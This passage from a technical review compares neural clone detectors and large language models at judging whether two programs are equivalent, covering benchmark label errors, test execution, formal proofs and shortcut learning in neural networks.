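| CodeBERT | BigCloneBench, new tasks | 67% | about 23% |
| CodeBERT | SemanticCloneBench | 26% | 63% |
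| CodeT5 | SemanticCloneBench | 72% | about 8% |
| CodeBERT | FEMPD | 3% | over 90% |
| ASTNN | BigCloneBench, names replaced | 37% | about 4% |
| TBCCD | OJClone, new problems 16 to 30 | 58% | about 15% |

The misses on OJClone and on Sonnekalb and colleagues' new tasks fit the explanation that detectors recognise tasks. CodeBERT's false alarms on FEMPD fit the loose-label explanation, and Higo (2024) also found that syntax-tree and deep-learning detectors tend to flag FEMPD pairs that behave differently. But FEMPD's non-clones are unusually hard to reject, and a detector that matched names or statement patterns would flag them too.

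Whether a detector mostly raises false alarms or mostly misses clones is weak evidence of why it fails. Heinze trained CodeBERT and CodeT5 on the same BigCloneBench pairs and tested them on the same SemanticCloneBench pairs, yet CodeBERT mostly raised false alarms and CodeT5 mostly missed clones. The labels and tasks were the same for both, so the difference must come from the networks, how they were trained, or where their scores fell relative to the threshold. Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms and increase misses without changing what the detector has learned.

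Loose labels are also a poor explanation for CodeBERT's false alarms on SemanticCloneBench, since answers to unrelated questions rarely share even a minor task.

A better test would compare false alarms within a single dataset, using one detector and one threshold. Some of the non-clone pairs would share a minor task, such as two long methods that both write a log file, and the rest would share none. A detector that had learned BigCloneBench's loose rule should flag the first group much more often. To rule out matching names as the cause, the pairs in both groups would need the same degree of vocabulary overlap.

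### An experiment to divide up the fall

Several of these causes can act together. When labels depend on a shared task, they reward a network for recognising tasks, distinctive names make the tasks easy to recognise, and ordinary training does little to make the network learn more. Liu and colleagues reduced the loss on new tasks both by handling unknown words and by training on more varied tasks, which suggests that no single cause explains the whole loss. Kitsios and colleagues report that contrastive methods helped in nine of twelve experiments and made no difference in the other three, so the training objective seems to matter too.

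When causes overlap, their separate effects don't add up to the total. Suppose changing only the names lowers a detector's F1 by 0.25, changing only the tasks lowers it by 0.35, and changing both lowers it by 0.40. The separate effects add up to 0.60, more than the combined drop of 0.40, because a new task already makes many of the familiar names useless.

The average that SHAP uses for statements can also divide up this loss. In this invented example, new names lower the score by 0.25 if they are introduced first but by only 0.05 after the tasks have changed, an average of 0.15. New tasks lower it by 0.35 if they come first and by 0.15 if they come second, an average of 0.25. The two averages add up to the total loss of 0.40. The calculation needs only a score for each combination of changes, and it works for three or more causes.

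An experiment on Java code could produce those scores as follows:

1. Choose about 20 tasks and have people check clone pairs and non-clone pairs from each, including look-alike non-clones. Keep the original BigCloneBench labels alongside the corrected ones.
2. Train a detector on half the tasks in four ways, with original or corrected labels and with real names or placeholders.
3. Test each version on unfamiliar methods from both familiar and new tasks, with real names and with placeholders. Use corrected labels and the same share of clones in every test.
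4. Repeat the training with a contrastive objective, then swap the two halves of the tasks and run everything again.

This gives eight trained detectors for each half of the tasks and four test scores per detector, 64 scores in all. Replacing library calls as well would require another set of runs, because it can also remove the information a person would need to judge the pair.

If the drop in performance on new tasks disappeared when the detector was trained on code with placeholders in place of names, names would be the main cause. If it disappeared when the labels were corrected, the main cause would be errors in the original labels. If the drop remained after both changes but shrank under contrastive training, that would suggest the training objective was responsible. If none of these changes helped much, the detector would probably need many more tasks or a different kind of input.

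Checking the pairs would take the most time. In Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's audit, only about 7 percent of the sampled semantic clones were real, so finding 1,000 by random sampling would mean reading about 15,000 pairs. At the original judges' pace of 13 seconds per method, that would take one reader about 108 hours, and careful judgements would take longer. Contest programs come with tested answers, so they would need much less checking, but they use few specialised library calls, so the measured effect of vocabulary would probably be too small.

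Inoue's thesis already covers part of this design by combining changed names with verified labels. But Inoue didn't train the models on any of FEMPD's tasks, so the thesis can't compare familiar tasks with new ones. Liu and colleagues made that comparison on tested programs but didn't replace the names.

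## Whether large language models judge equivalence better

None of the neural detectors that Heinze trained on BigCloneBench beat the 0.76 baseline on FEMPD, which comes from answering yes for every pair. In Inoue's tests, GPT-4.1, a general language model with no special training on clone pairs, scored 0.86 on FEMPD.

A person gives a large language model two code fragments and a definition of a clone, and the model answers yes or no, so there is no threshold to set. The wording of the question partly replaces the labels used to train a detector, since it specifies which differences matter.

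### Five models on two collections of code

Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, tested five models from early 2025 or before. One, o3-mini, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The researchers built five datasets from the contest programs in CodeNet and two from BigCloneBench. The main dataset from each source has 700 clone pairs and 700 non-clone pairs in Java, with the same spread of textual similarity.

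They also compared four prompts. With the "same problem" prompt below, they asked the model whether the two programs solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs. With the "clones" prompt, they asked it to reason in detail about whether the programs are clones, without defining "clone". The BigCloneBench scores come from subtracting the published differences, so the last digit is approximate.

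| Model | CodeNet, "same problem" | BigCloneBench, "same problem" | CodeNet, "clones" | BigCloneBench, "clones" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Always yes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

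Every model does worse on BigCloneBench, usually by a wide margin. Scores hardly changed when Zhu and colleagues used C, C++ or Python programs from CodeNet instead of Java ones, so the source of the pairs affects scores far more than the language does. The prompt also has a large effect, since the "clones" prompt doubles Mistral's score on CodeNet but cuts GPT-4o-mini's by more than half.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Zhu and colleagues asked each question five times. With each prompt, o3-mini gave the same answer all five times on more than 90 percent of the CodeNet pairs. Llama changed its answer on at least 40 percent of them, yet its F1 varied by only about 0.03, because the additional clones it found in one run roughly offset the ones it newly missed. A steady F1 therefore doesn't mean that someone can rely on the model's individual verdicts.

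Questioning a model's answer can also change its verdict. In *HyClone*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) asked three models to reconsider their answers on pairs of Python functions. When asked within the same conversation, DeepSeek-V3 reversed 76 percent of its verdicts, and its accuracy fell from 84 to 16 percent. The other two models reversed fewer than 5 percent of theirs.

### Pairs that a rough impression cannot settle

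The CodeNet non-clones in these tests solve different problems, and o3-mini almost never mistook them for clones. In the running example, such a pair might be sum_positive and a function that reverses a string. A model can reject that pair with only a rough idea of what each function does.

The version of sum_positive with the reversed comparison sign is a better test. Like the original, it adds up some of the numbers in a list, so a model has to work out which numbers each version adds. The one-line rewrite tests for the opposite mistake, which is rejecting equivalent code because its text differs. A good test needs both kinds of pair, because a model could get every rewrite right by always answering yes, or every look-alike right by answering no whenever it sees a difference.

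Contest entries that failed the judges' tests are another source of hard non-clones. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) paired correct entries with each other and with incorrect entries to the same problem. Recognising the problem doesn't help to distinguish these pairs, because both programs always attempt the same one. When both programs were in the same language, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters judged all the equivalent pairs equivalent, but also at least 97 percent of the non-equivalent ones. A Mistral model of the same size had scored 0.93 in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, probably by recognising which programs address the same problem. However, the prompts differed, and Sun and colleagues included the problem description, which may have encouraged the model to answer yes.

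OpenAI's o4-mini did much better, correctly judging 80 to 84 percent of equivalent pairs within one language and 83 to 93 percent of non-equivalent pairs. It did about as well when the two programs were in different languages and so had much less text in common. Problem difficulty mattered more. It accepted 83 percent of equivalent pairs and 6 percent of non-equivalent pairs on the easiest problems, compared with 54 and 33 percent on the hardest. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, its accuracy would fall from about 89 percent on the easiest problems to 60 percent on the hardest.

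o4-mini's answers were also less stable than o3-mini's had been on easier pairs. In a separate test of 900 pairs, o4-mini gave inconsistent answers across three runs on 18 percent of them.

### EquiBench

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) built *EquiBench*, a test of 2,400 program pairs in six categories. Each category has 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent pairs, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. They tested 17 models, all from early 2025 or before.

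| Category | What changes between the two programs | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Some code is missing, which may or may not have had an effect | 47.9% | 68.8% |
| CUDA (for graphics processors) | Loops and memory use, reorganised for speed | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| x86-64 assembly | Instructions, replaced by a search for faster ones | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Python contest entries | The algorithm | 67.3% | 84.2% |
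| Python contest entries | Variable names | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Python contest entries | The algorithm and variable names | 67.0% | 83.2% |

o3-mini did best overall, with 78 percent. Changing the variable names as well as the algorithm lowered the average by only 0.3 points, which fits Inoue's finding that language models depend little on names.

The C category is harder than its description suggests. Its programs average 541 lines, and a pair counts as equivalent only if the two programs' internal states match at every corresponding point, which is stricter than producing the same output.

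On CUDA programs, o3-mini accepted only 27.5 percent of the equivalent pairs and rejected 90.5 percent of the non-equivalent ones. Li and colleagues made the non-equivalent pairs from unrelated programs, which made them easier to reject. The model seems to have judged pairs non-equivalent mostly because their code looked different.

A small follow-up with look-alike programs supports this. Li and colleagues took a pair of CUDA programs that o3-mini had correctly called equivalent and deleted an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for each other. Without it, one thread can read data before another has finished writing it. They tested two such deletions separately, and o3-mini still called the programs equivalent both times. It found the error after they hinted that synchronisation instructions were missing.

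### Results from 2026

Large language models score much higher on newer tests that use short programs. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) contains 67,658 pairs, made by applying one to five small edits to short Python exercises. Five kinds of edit, such as renaming a variable or turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, preserve behaviour. Four kinds change it, including the reversed comparison in the running example. Each non-equivalent pair has exactly one edit that changes behaviour, and a failed test confirms the change.

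The researchers tested five models on a sample of 4,500 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. They asked whether the programs in each pair were equivalent, which edit had changed the behaviour (for non-equivalent pairs only), and which edits, in order, had produced the new program.

| Model | Equivalence | Edit that changed behaviour | All edits in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% | 26.8% |
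| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% | 39.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 61.1% | 20.0% |

Saghatchian and colleagues conclude that accuracy at judging equivalence overstates how well models reason about changes to code. The second column is good evidence of this for Mistral-Small, which often detects a difference without identifying its cause. The last column is weaker evidence, because a programmer can be sure that two functions behave alike without being able to list the edits that turned one into the other.

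Qwen3's accuracy depends on reasoning step by step before it answers. Without an instruction to do so, its score fell from 98 percent after one edit to 79 percent after five, but with the instruction it stayed above 99 percent throughout. Similar instructions barely helped the models Li and colleagues tried on EquiBench, perhaps because a model can check small edits one at a time but can't check a reorganised program that way.

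*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer and stronger models on pairs from FEMPD. GPT-5.6-Sol was right on 98.8 percent of 86 pairs and Kimi-K3 on 95.3 percent. These scores are not comparable with GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.86 on the full dataset, because Fang and colleagues kept only pairs whose labels they could confirm by running the code. That left 994 of the 1,342 equivalent pairs but only 159 of the 852 non-equivalent pairs. FEMPD's non-equivalent pairs had already passed one round of generated tests, so the 693 that were dropped probably include the hardest pairs, which differ only on unusual inputs, and some mislabeled ones.

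Fang and colleagues then made the task harder by chaining methods, so that each method's output became the next one's input. Two chains of ten methods are equivalent if all ten pairs are, and the non-equivalent chains contain one pair that differs. GPT-5.6-Sol still recognised 99 percent of the non-equivalent chains, but it accepted only 46 percent of the equivalent ones, down from 98 percent for single pairs.

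Errors on single pairs could explain this drop, even if chaining adds no difficulty of its own. If the model wrongly rejected 7.5 percent of equivalent pairs, independently of one another, it would accept 0.925¹⁰, or 46 percent, of equivalent chains of ten. Its one error on 43 single equivalent pairs is compatible with a rate that high. Either way, accuracy near 99 percent on a few dozen short pairs doesn't guarantee reliable judgments on longer programs.

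### Correct answers that count as errors

Low scores on BigCloneBench are hard to interpret because so many of its labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues measured recall separately for pairs with different degrees of textual similarity, after replacing names with placeholders. The table gives each model's best recall with any of the four prompts:

| Textual similarity | o3-mini, CodeNet | o3-mini, BigCloneBench | Mistral, CodeNet | Mistral, BigCloneBench |
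|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 20 to 40% | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 40 to 60% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 60 to 80% | 0.96 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 80 to under 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CodeNet, o3-mini finds nearly as many rewritten clones as copied ones. On BigCloneBench, it finds an average of only 4 percent of the rewritten ones over the three lowest bands. In the audit by Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, only about 6 percent of the benchmark's semantic clone pairs were real, so even a perfect judge would have a recall of about 6 percent. The two studies measure similarity differently, and the pairs o3-mini found may not be the real clones. But its recall is about what a good judge would get with bad labels, and GPT-4o agreed with the auditors on nearly all of their pairs.

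Zhu and colleagues rank Mistral as the best model on these BigCloneBench pairs. If the audit's figure applies to these pairs, the ranking is misleading. Mistral accepted 47 percent of the labelled clones that share fewer than 20 percent of their tokens, and at least 41 of those 47 percentage points would be false alarms.

Fang and colleagues ran a sample of BigCloneBench's clone pairs and found that the two methods in most pairs gave different results, which is further evidence against the labels. They therefore excluded the benchmark. Their test is stricter than the audit's, because two methods can share a main purpose and still give different results.

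Contest labels are better but not perfect. Sun and colleagues examined 81 pairs on which o4-mini had repeatedly disagreed with the label, and found that the model was right on 17. In 13 of these, the problem allowed more than one valid answer, so two correct programs could print different output. Two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged the same 81 pairs. All three models disagreed with the label on 24 pairs, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that those pairs are difficult. Some of the 24 may instead have wrong labels, since good judges should all disagree with a wrong label. The results can't show how accurate the two newer models are in general, because the researchers chose the pairs because o4-mini had repeatedly disagreed with their labels.

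### Code that the model may have read before

Wrong labels make language models look worse than they are, but models can also score too high if they saw the test programs in training. CodeNet, OJClone and BigCloneBench have been public for years, and models learn from large amounts of public code. Sun and colleagues think the source of their contest programs was probably in the training data of the models they tested, and Kitsios and colleagues raised the same concern about OJClone.

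A model could benefit from this by memorising the labels of particular pairs, or by memorising the problems and recognising which one a program solves. Memorised labels are unlikely to explain o3-mini's results, because they would have raised its score on BigCloneBench too. Memorised problems are a more serious concern. A model trained on many solutions to a contest problem can recognise another solution to it, which is enough to label a pair correctly on CodeNet and OJClone. The smaller detectors seem to do the same with their 15 training tasks, but such a model would have thousands, so a test would rarely include one it hadn't been trained on.

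The pairs of correct and incorrect entries reduce this advantage because both programs address the same problem. The edited programs in *SCRBench* also reduce it, since a model may have memorized the original exercise but must still detect that one sign has changed. Problems published after a model's training ended would be a cleaner test, especially if the researchers compared the results with those on similar older problems.

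### Running both programs

A model's verdict is only an opinion about what the code would do, and for many functions it is easy to run the code and see. HyClone, the system that Liang and colleagues built for Python, does this when the model's first answer is no:

1. The model writes a set of test inputs for each of the two functions.
2. HyClone runs each function on its own inputs and discards those that cause errors.
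3. It runs both functions on both sets of inputs and compares the outputs.
4. If the outputs match on at least 80 percent of each set, it changes the verdict to yes.

Liang and colleagues tested it on 751 pairs of Python functions, with 16 inputs per function:

| Model | Recall, model alone | Recall, HyClone | Precision, model alone | Precision, HyClone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
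| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Running the code recovers many clones that the models missed and nearly removes the differences between the models. But half of the pairs that HyClone reports are still not clones. HyClone doesn't check the pairs that the model first labels as clones, so it can't remove the model's false positives.

The 80 percent rule adds new mistakes. With 16 inputs, two functions can disagree on three and still count as clones, although one real disagreement proves that they behave differently. Some tolerance makes sense for rounding errors, such as the difference between the loop and the built-in sum on ten copies of 0.1. It would be safer to allow a small numerical difference in each output than to ignore up to a fifth of the results.

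The running example shows how much agreement on tests can prove. Almost any list distinguishes sum_positive from the sign-reversed version. But if someone instead changes "n > 0" to "n > 1", the changed function differs from the original on lists of whole numbers only when the list contains a 1.

If a test generator makes lists of five random whole numbers from −100 to 100, only about 2.5 percent of the lists contain a 1. The two functions would match on all 16 tests 67 percent of the time (0.975¹⁶) and pass as clones. Under the 80 percent rule they would pass almost every time, since they would fail only if at least four of the 16 lists contained a 1.

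In general, if two functions differ on a share d of the inputs a generator produces, then k independent random tests all agree with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. Agreement on 16 tests rules out a share above 17 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 tests. Even then, the result covers only the kind of input the generator produces, so if it never produces a 1, no number of tests will reveal the difference.

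A language model can do better than random testing because it can read the code and choose inputs to suit it. If one piece of code checks "n > 1" and the other checks "n > 0", for example, the model can try the number 1. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) applies this idea in a method called ProbeGen, in which a model looks for an input on which two pieces of code behave differently. If it finds one, running the code confirms the difference, even if the model's reasoning was unsound. If it finds none, the two pieces may still differ on an input it didn't try.

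### Proving that two programs agree

A proof can cover every input. To prove that the loop in sum_positive and its one-line rewrite agree on all lists of whole numbers, it is enough to show that after any number of steps, the loop's running total equals the sum of the positive numbers so far. This holds at the start, when both are 0. If the next number is positive, both grow by that number, and otherwise neither changes. The two are therefore still equal at the end of the list, where the running total is the loop's answer. The argument fails for the version with "n > 1" when the next number is 1.

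Language models can now write such proofs in a form that a computer can check. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the changes that LLVM, a widely used compiler system, makes to speed up programs. Its system, Trivet, uses GPT-5.5 to try to complete a proof that a change is valid and, at the same time, to look for an input on which the changed program gives a wrong result. The proof checker Lean then verifies whatever the model produces, so a mistake by the model wastes time but can't lead to a wrong verdict.

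Trivet proved all 74 valid changes in the test and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. It left the other undecided, which Rice's theorem implies can happen with any checker of this kind. Alive2, an established tool, could handle 30 of the valid changes without loops. It proved 20 of them within a limit of two hours each, while Trivet proved all 30.

These results don't carry over directly to clone detection. Liao and colleagues tested a slightly different relation, in which the new code must match the old only where the old code's behaviour is defined. The programs were short, handled only whole numbers and had at most one simple loop. Proofs for loop-free changes took 11 minutes on average, which is far too slow for searching a codebase but acceptable for confirming a few suspected clones. Proving that two Java methods copy a file in the same way would also first require someone to describe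 the file system in the proof checker's language.

In real projects, a fragment's behaviour may also depend on code elsewhere. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites, where a model must judge whether two patches have the same effect. One patch crashes because it calls "format", which Django defines as its own function in the same file, though a model or a hurried programmer might assume it is Python's built-in one. A model may find this definition by searching the project, but it can't from the two fragments alone.

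Two other projects combine language models with formal checks. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) turns a model's explanation of why two programs are equivalent into logical statements and checks those. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) uses checks to produce training material. A model writes a variant of a Haskell program. If the variant is subtly different, the task is to find an input that exposes the difference. If it is equivalent, the task is to write a proof that a computer can check. These training pairs get their labels from a failed test or a finished proof instead of from a judge who has 13 seconds for each method.

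## What the gap shows about generalisation in machine learning

Researchers usually test a detector on pairs they set aside at random before training. The score is a good estimate of how the detector would do on further pairs from the same source. If it gets 95 percent of 10,000 test pairs right, the margin of error is only about 0.4 percentage points. But that margin assumes that further pairs would contain the same kinds of code in the same proportions, so it doesn't apply to pairs from other sources.

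### Two features that usually agree

Suppose half the pairs in a training set are clones, and a learner can use two yes-or-no features: whether the fragments share distinctive vocabulary and whether they behave the same. Vocabulary matches the label on 95 percent of pairs and behaviour on 93 percent. Behaviour could easily match less often than vocabulary if some labels are wrong, and on BigCloneBench's semantic clones it would match on far fewer than 93 percent of pairs.

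Multiplying the rates gives the share of each kind of pair if each feature is equally accurate on clones and non-clones and the two features' errors are independent. The table also includes two new datasets. Vocabulary agrees with the label on 50 percent of pairs in one and 5 percent in the other, while behaviour still agrees on 93 percent in both.

| Vocabulary agrees with label | Behaviour agrees with label | Training source | Vocabulary uninformative | Vocabulary reversed |
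|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 88.35% | 46.5% | 4.65% |
| yes | no | 6.65% | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| no | yes | 4.65% | 46.5% | 88.35% |
| no | no | 0.35% | 3.5% | 6.65% |
| **Score using vocabulary** | | **95%** | **50%** | **5%** |
| **Score using behaviour** | | **93%** | **93%** | **93%** |

Student programs that all call their variables "i" and "n" are close to the uninformative case. A dataset for the reversed case could include clones like sum_positive and its one-line rewrite, and non-clones like sum_positive and its sign-reversed look-alike.

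The reversed dataset contains the same four kinds of pair as the training source, and only their proportions differ. Yet the score of a learner that uses vocabulary falls from 95 percent to 5 percent.

Testing on held-out pairs can't reveal this problem. A detector that relies on vocabulary scores two points higher on them, so anyone who chooses the detector with the best held-out score will choose the one that fails elsewhere. Letting the learner use both features doesn't help. When the features disagree, vocabulary is right 59 percent of the time (6.65 out of 11.3), so the most accurate rule still follows vocabulary, and a larger training set would only strengthen the evidence for that rule.

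### Shortcuts and underspecification

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this sort under the name "shortcut learning". It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on systematically different data.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, because the moons were smaller, so nothing in those images indicated that shape was the feature that mattered.

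Geirhos and colleagues call this "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". The network did generalise, since it could classify new images by location, but it used a feature the researchers didn't care about.

Location and shape were equally accurate in the star and moon images, whereas vocabulary is more accurate than behaviour in the clone example. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat these as separate problems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. When the shortcut is more accurate on the training source, the best-scoring model has to use it, which they call a structural failure. They call the training underspecified when several rules are equally accurate. The clone example would become underspecified if vocabulary and behaviour each agreed with 95 percent of the labels. The rule a network learned could then depend on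 the random numbers used to start training.

If the failure is structural, networks trained in the same way should share the same defects, whereas if the problem is underspecification, they should score alike on held-out data but differ from each other on new data. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and found them in all four.

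There is little evidence of this kind for clone detectors. Arshad and colleagues trained one version of CodeBERT and Heinze trained another, and the two did about equally badly on SemanticCloneBench. That looks more like a structural failure, but two versions are far too few to tell.

### The preference for simple features

A network may rely on the shortcut even when the intended feature predicts the training labels better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this with artificial data. It measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. One feature needed only one piece but allowed at most 95 percent accuracy, while the others needed six pieces each and allowed perfect accuracy.

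The trained networks scored about 95 percent. When Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50 percent, so the networks had not used any of the complex features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Networks of the same kind could learn the complex features, and reached 100 percent with the same number of examples when the researchers removed the simple feature before training.

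More data can overcome this preference in some cases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way of describing the training labels in as few bits as possible:

total cost = L + N × h

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and h is the average number of bits needed to record each label given the rule's prediction. A more complex rule has a larger L, so it gives a shorter total description only if its h is smaller and N is large enough.

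In the clone example, a rule based on vocabulary is right 95 percent of the time and costs 0.286 bits per label. Suppose that a rule based on behaviour takes 10,000 more bits to describe. If it were right 97 percent of the time, it would cost 0.194 bits per label and pay off after about 109,000 pairs. At 93 percent it costs 0.366 bits per label, so no amount of data would make it the better choice. (A rule that weighed both features would eventually cost least, but it would give the same yes-or-no answers as vocabulary alone.)

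Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits that also carried a misleading colour or watermark. The training-set size at which networks switched features closely matched the prediction, with a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task, though the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change. In one version, more data did harm because networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks, which took longer to learn but predicted the training labels better.

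Even with eight million labelled pairs, BigCloneBench is poorly suited to teaching detectors about behaviour, partly because its labels match shared tasks much better than equal behaviour. Extra pairs therefore mainly train detectors to recognise tasks.

Other recent work suggests that the preference for simple features is not a fixed property of neural networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces much of it to ReLU, a function that many networks apply to their internal values, and adjusts the preference by learning a different function for each dataset. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines another of Shah and colleagues' tests, in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Shah and colleagues had found that replacing the photograph did not change the networks' answers. The newer paper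 finds that the strongest components inside the networks do pick up the photograph. Both findings can be true because a network may contain information that does not affect its answer.

### Word overlap in language inference

Language researchers found a very similar problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs. BERT, the language model whose design CodeBERT follows, classifies about 84 percent of MNLI's held-out pairs correctly.

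McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were judging that one sentence implied another whenever the first contained all the words of the second. In the MNLI training set, that rule gives the right answer for 2,158 of the pairs it applies to and the wrong one for 261. About half of those 261 pairs have a negation in the first sentence only, so a network could handle them with a second shortcut. That leaves 128 clear counterexamples, or about one in 3,000 training pairs.

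They built a test set called HANS with 30,000 pairs, all of which have this overlap. In half of them the first sentence implies the second. The other half are misleading and come in three kinds:

- The words appear in a different order: "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- The words form an unbroken run: "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't imply "The actor danced".
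- The words form a whole clause: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The artist slept".

BERT and three other networks trained on MNLI predicted "yes" for almost every example in HANS. They scored nearly perfectly on the half where "yes" was correct and mostly below 10 percent on the misleading half. Crowd workers averaged 76 percent but did equally well on both halves, so their errors had a different cause. Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

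The misleading pairs in HANS correspond to look-alike non-clones, and a network that always outputs yes resembles CodeBERT on FEMPD. But HANS isolates the shortcut better than most clone tests because it uses the same definition of a correct answer as the training data, whereas moving from BigCloneBench to FEMPD changes both the code and the definition of a clone.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training data. BERT's score on HANS rose sharply, and its score on MNLI didn't fall. To check whether BERT had only memorised sentence patterns, they left some patterns out of the additions and tested it on those. It handled some of them well but got 0 percent on passive sentences where the right answer was "yes", probably because the added passives all had the answer "no" and BERT had learned a new shortcut, answering "no" to passives.

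Chance also played a part. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0 and 66 percent. This is what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. But no copy scored above 14 percent on misleading pairs whose second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, or above 24 percent on those whose second sentence is a clause from the first, so different random choices alone would not have been enough.

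### What later models did on HANS

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that DeBERTa-v3-base, a later network with as many layers as BERT, scored 98.5 percent on the word-order part of HANS after training on MNLI. If half of those pairs are misleading, it must have got at least 97 percent of the misleading ones right. BERT was trained on the same labelled data, so that data does not force a network to learn the shortcut. Better pre-training is the most likely reason for the improvement, though the network's design had also changed.

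In *UNMASK* (2026), three copies of BERT trained on MNLI in the ordinary way still averaged only 9.5 percent accuracy on the misleading word-order pairs. The best of the training methods designed to discourage shortcuts raised that to 55 percent.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested general language models on HANS without training them on it in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024). The table shows their accuracy on the three kinds of misleading pair, alongside the average for the 100 copies of BERT. The "three examples" came from MNLI, and "step by step" means the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer.

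| Model | Different order | Unbroken run | Whole clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 41% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama 2 70B, step by step | 70% | 45% | 25% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 100% | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 99% | 71% | 92% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 100% | 61% | 94% |

GPT-4, a 2023 model, does far better than BERT. It also gets more than 90 percent right on the other half, where the correct answer is "yes", so it isn't just answering "no" every time. When given three MNLI examples, Llama 2 does worse than BERT on all three kinds because it answers "yes" to nearly every pair.

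*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that examples had the opposite effect. Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one, and the larger models did best. The two results probably differ because Madaan and colleagues seem to have taken their examples from HANS itself, so the prompt could contain a misleading pair with its correct answer. They also searched the training data of two models they had built and found almost no text from HANS, so memorised test pairs are unlikely to explain good scores.

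Size alone doesn't account for the progress. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave language models a few examples of a grammatical task that fitted both a correct rule and a shortcut. Pre-training data explained more of the differences between models than size did, and models trained on more code tended to follow the correct rule more often. Newer models also use shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects and do worse when a familiar structure appears with an unfamiliar subject, though the study didn't test reasoning models.

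### From scores to abilities

The clone results justify claims about particular detectors, training data and tests. For example, CodeBERT trained on BigCloneBench wrongly flags nearly two thirds of the non-clones in SemanticCloneBench as clones. The claim that neural networks can't represent what programs do would need much more evidence, because it would have to hold for other networks and other training as well.

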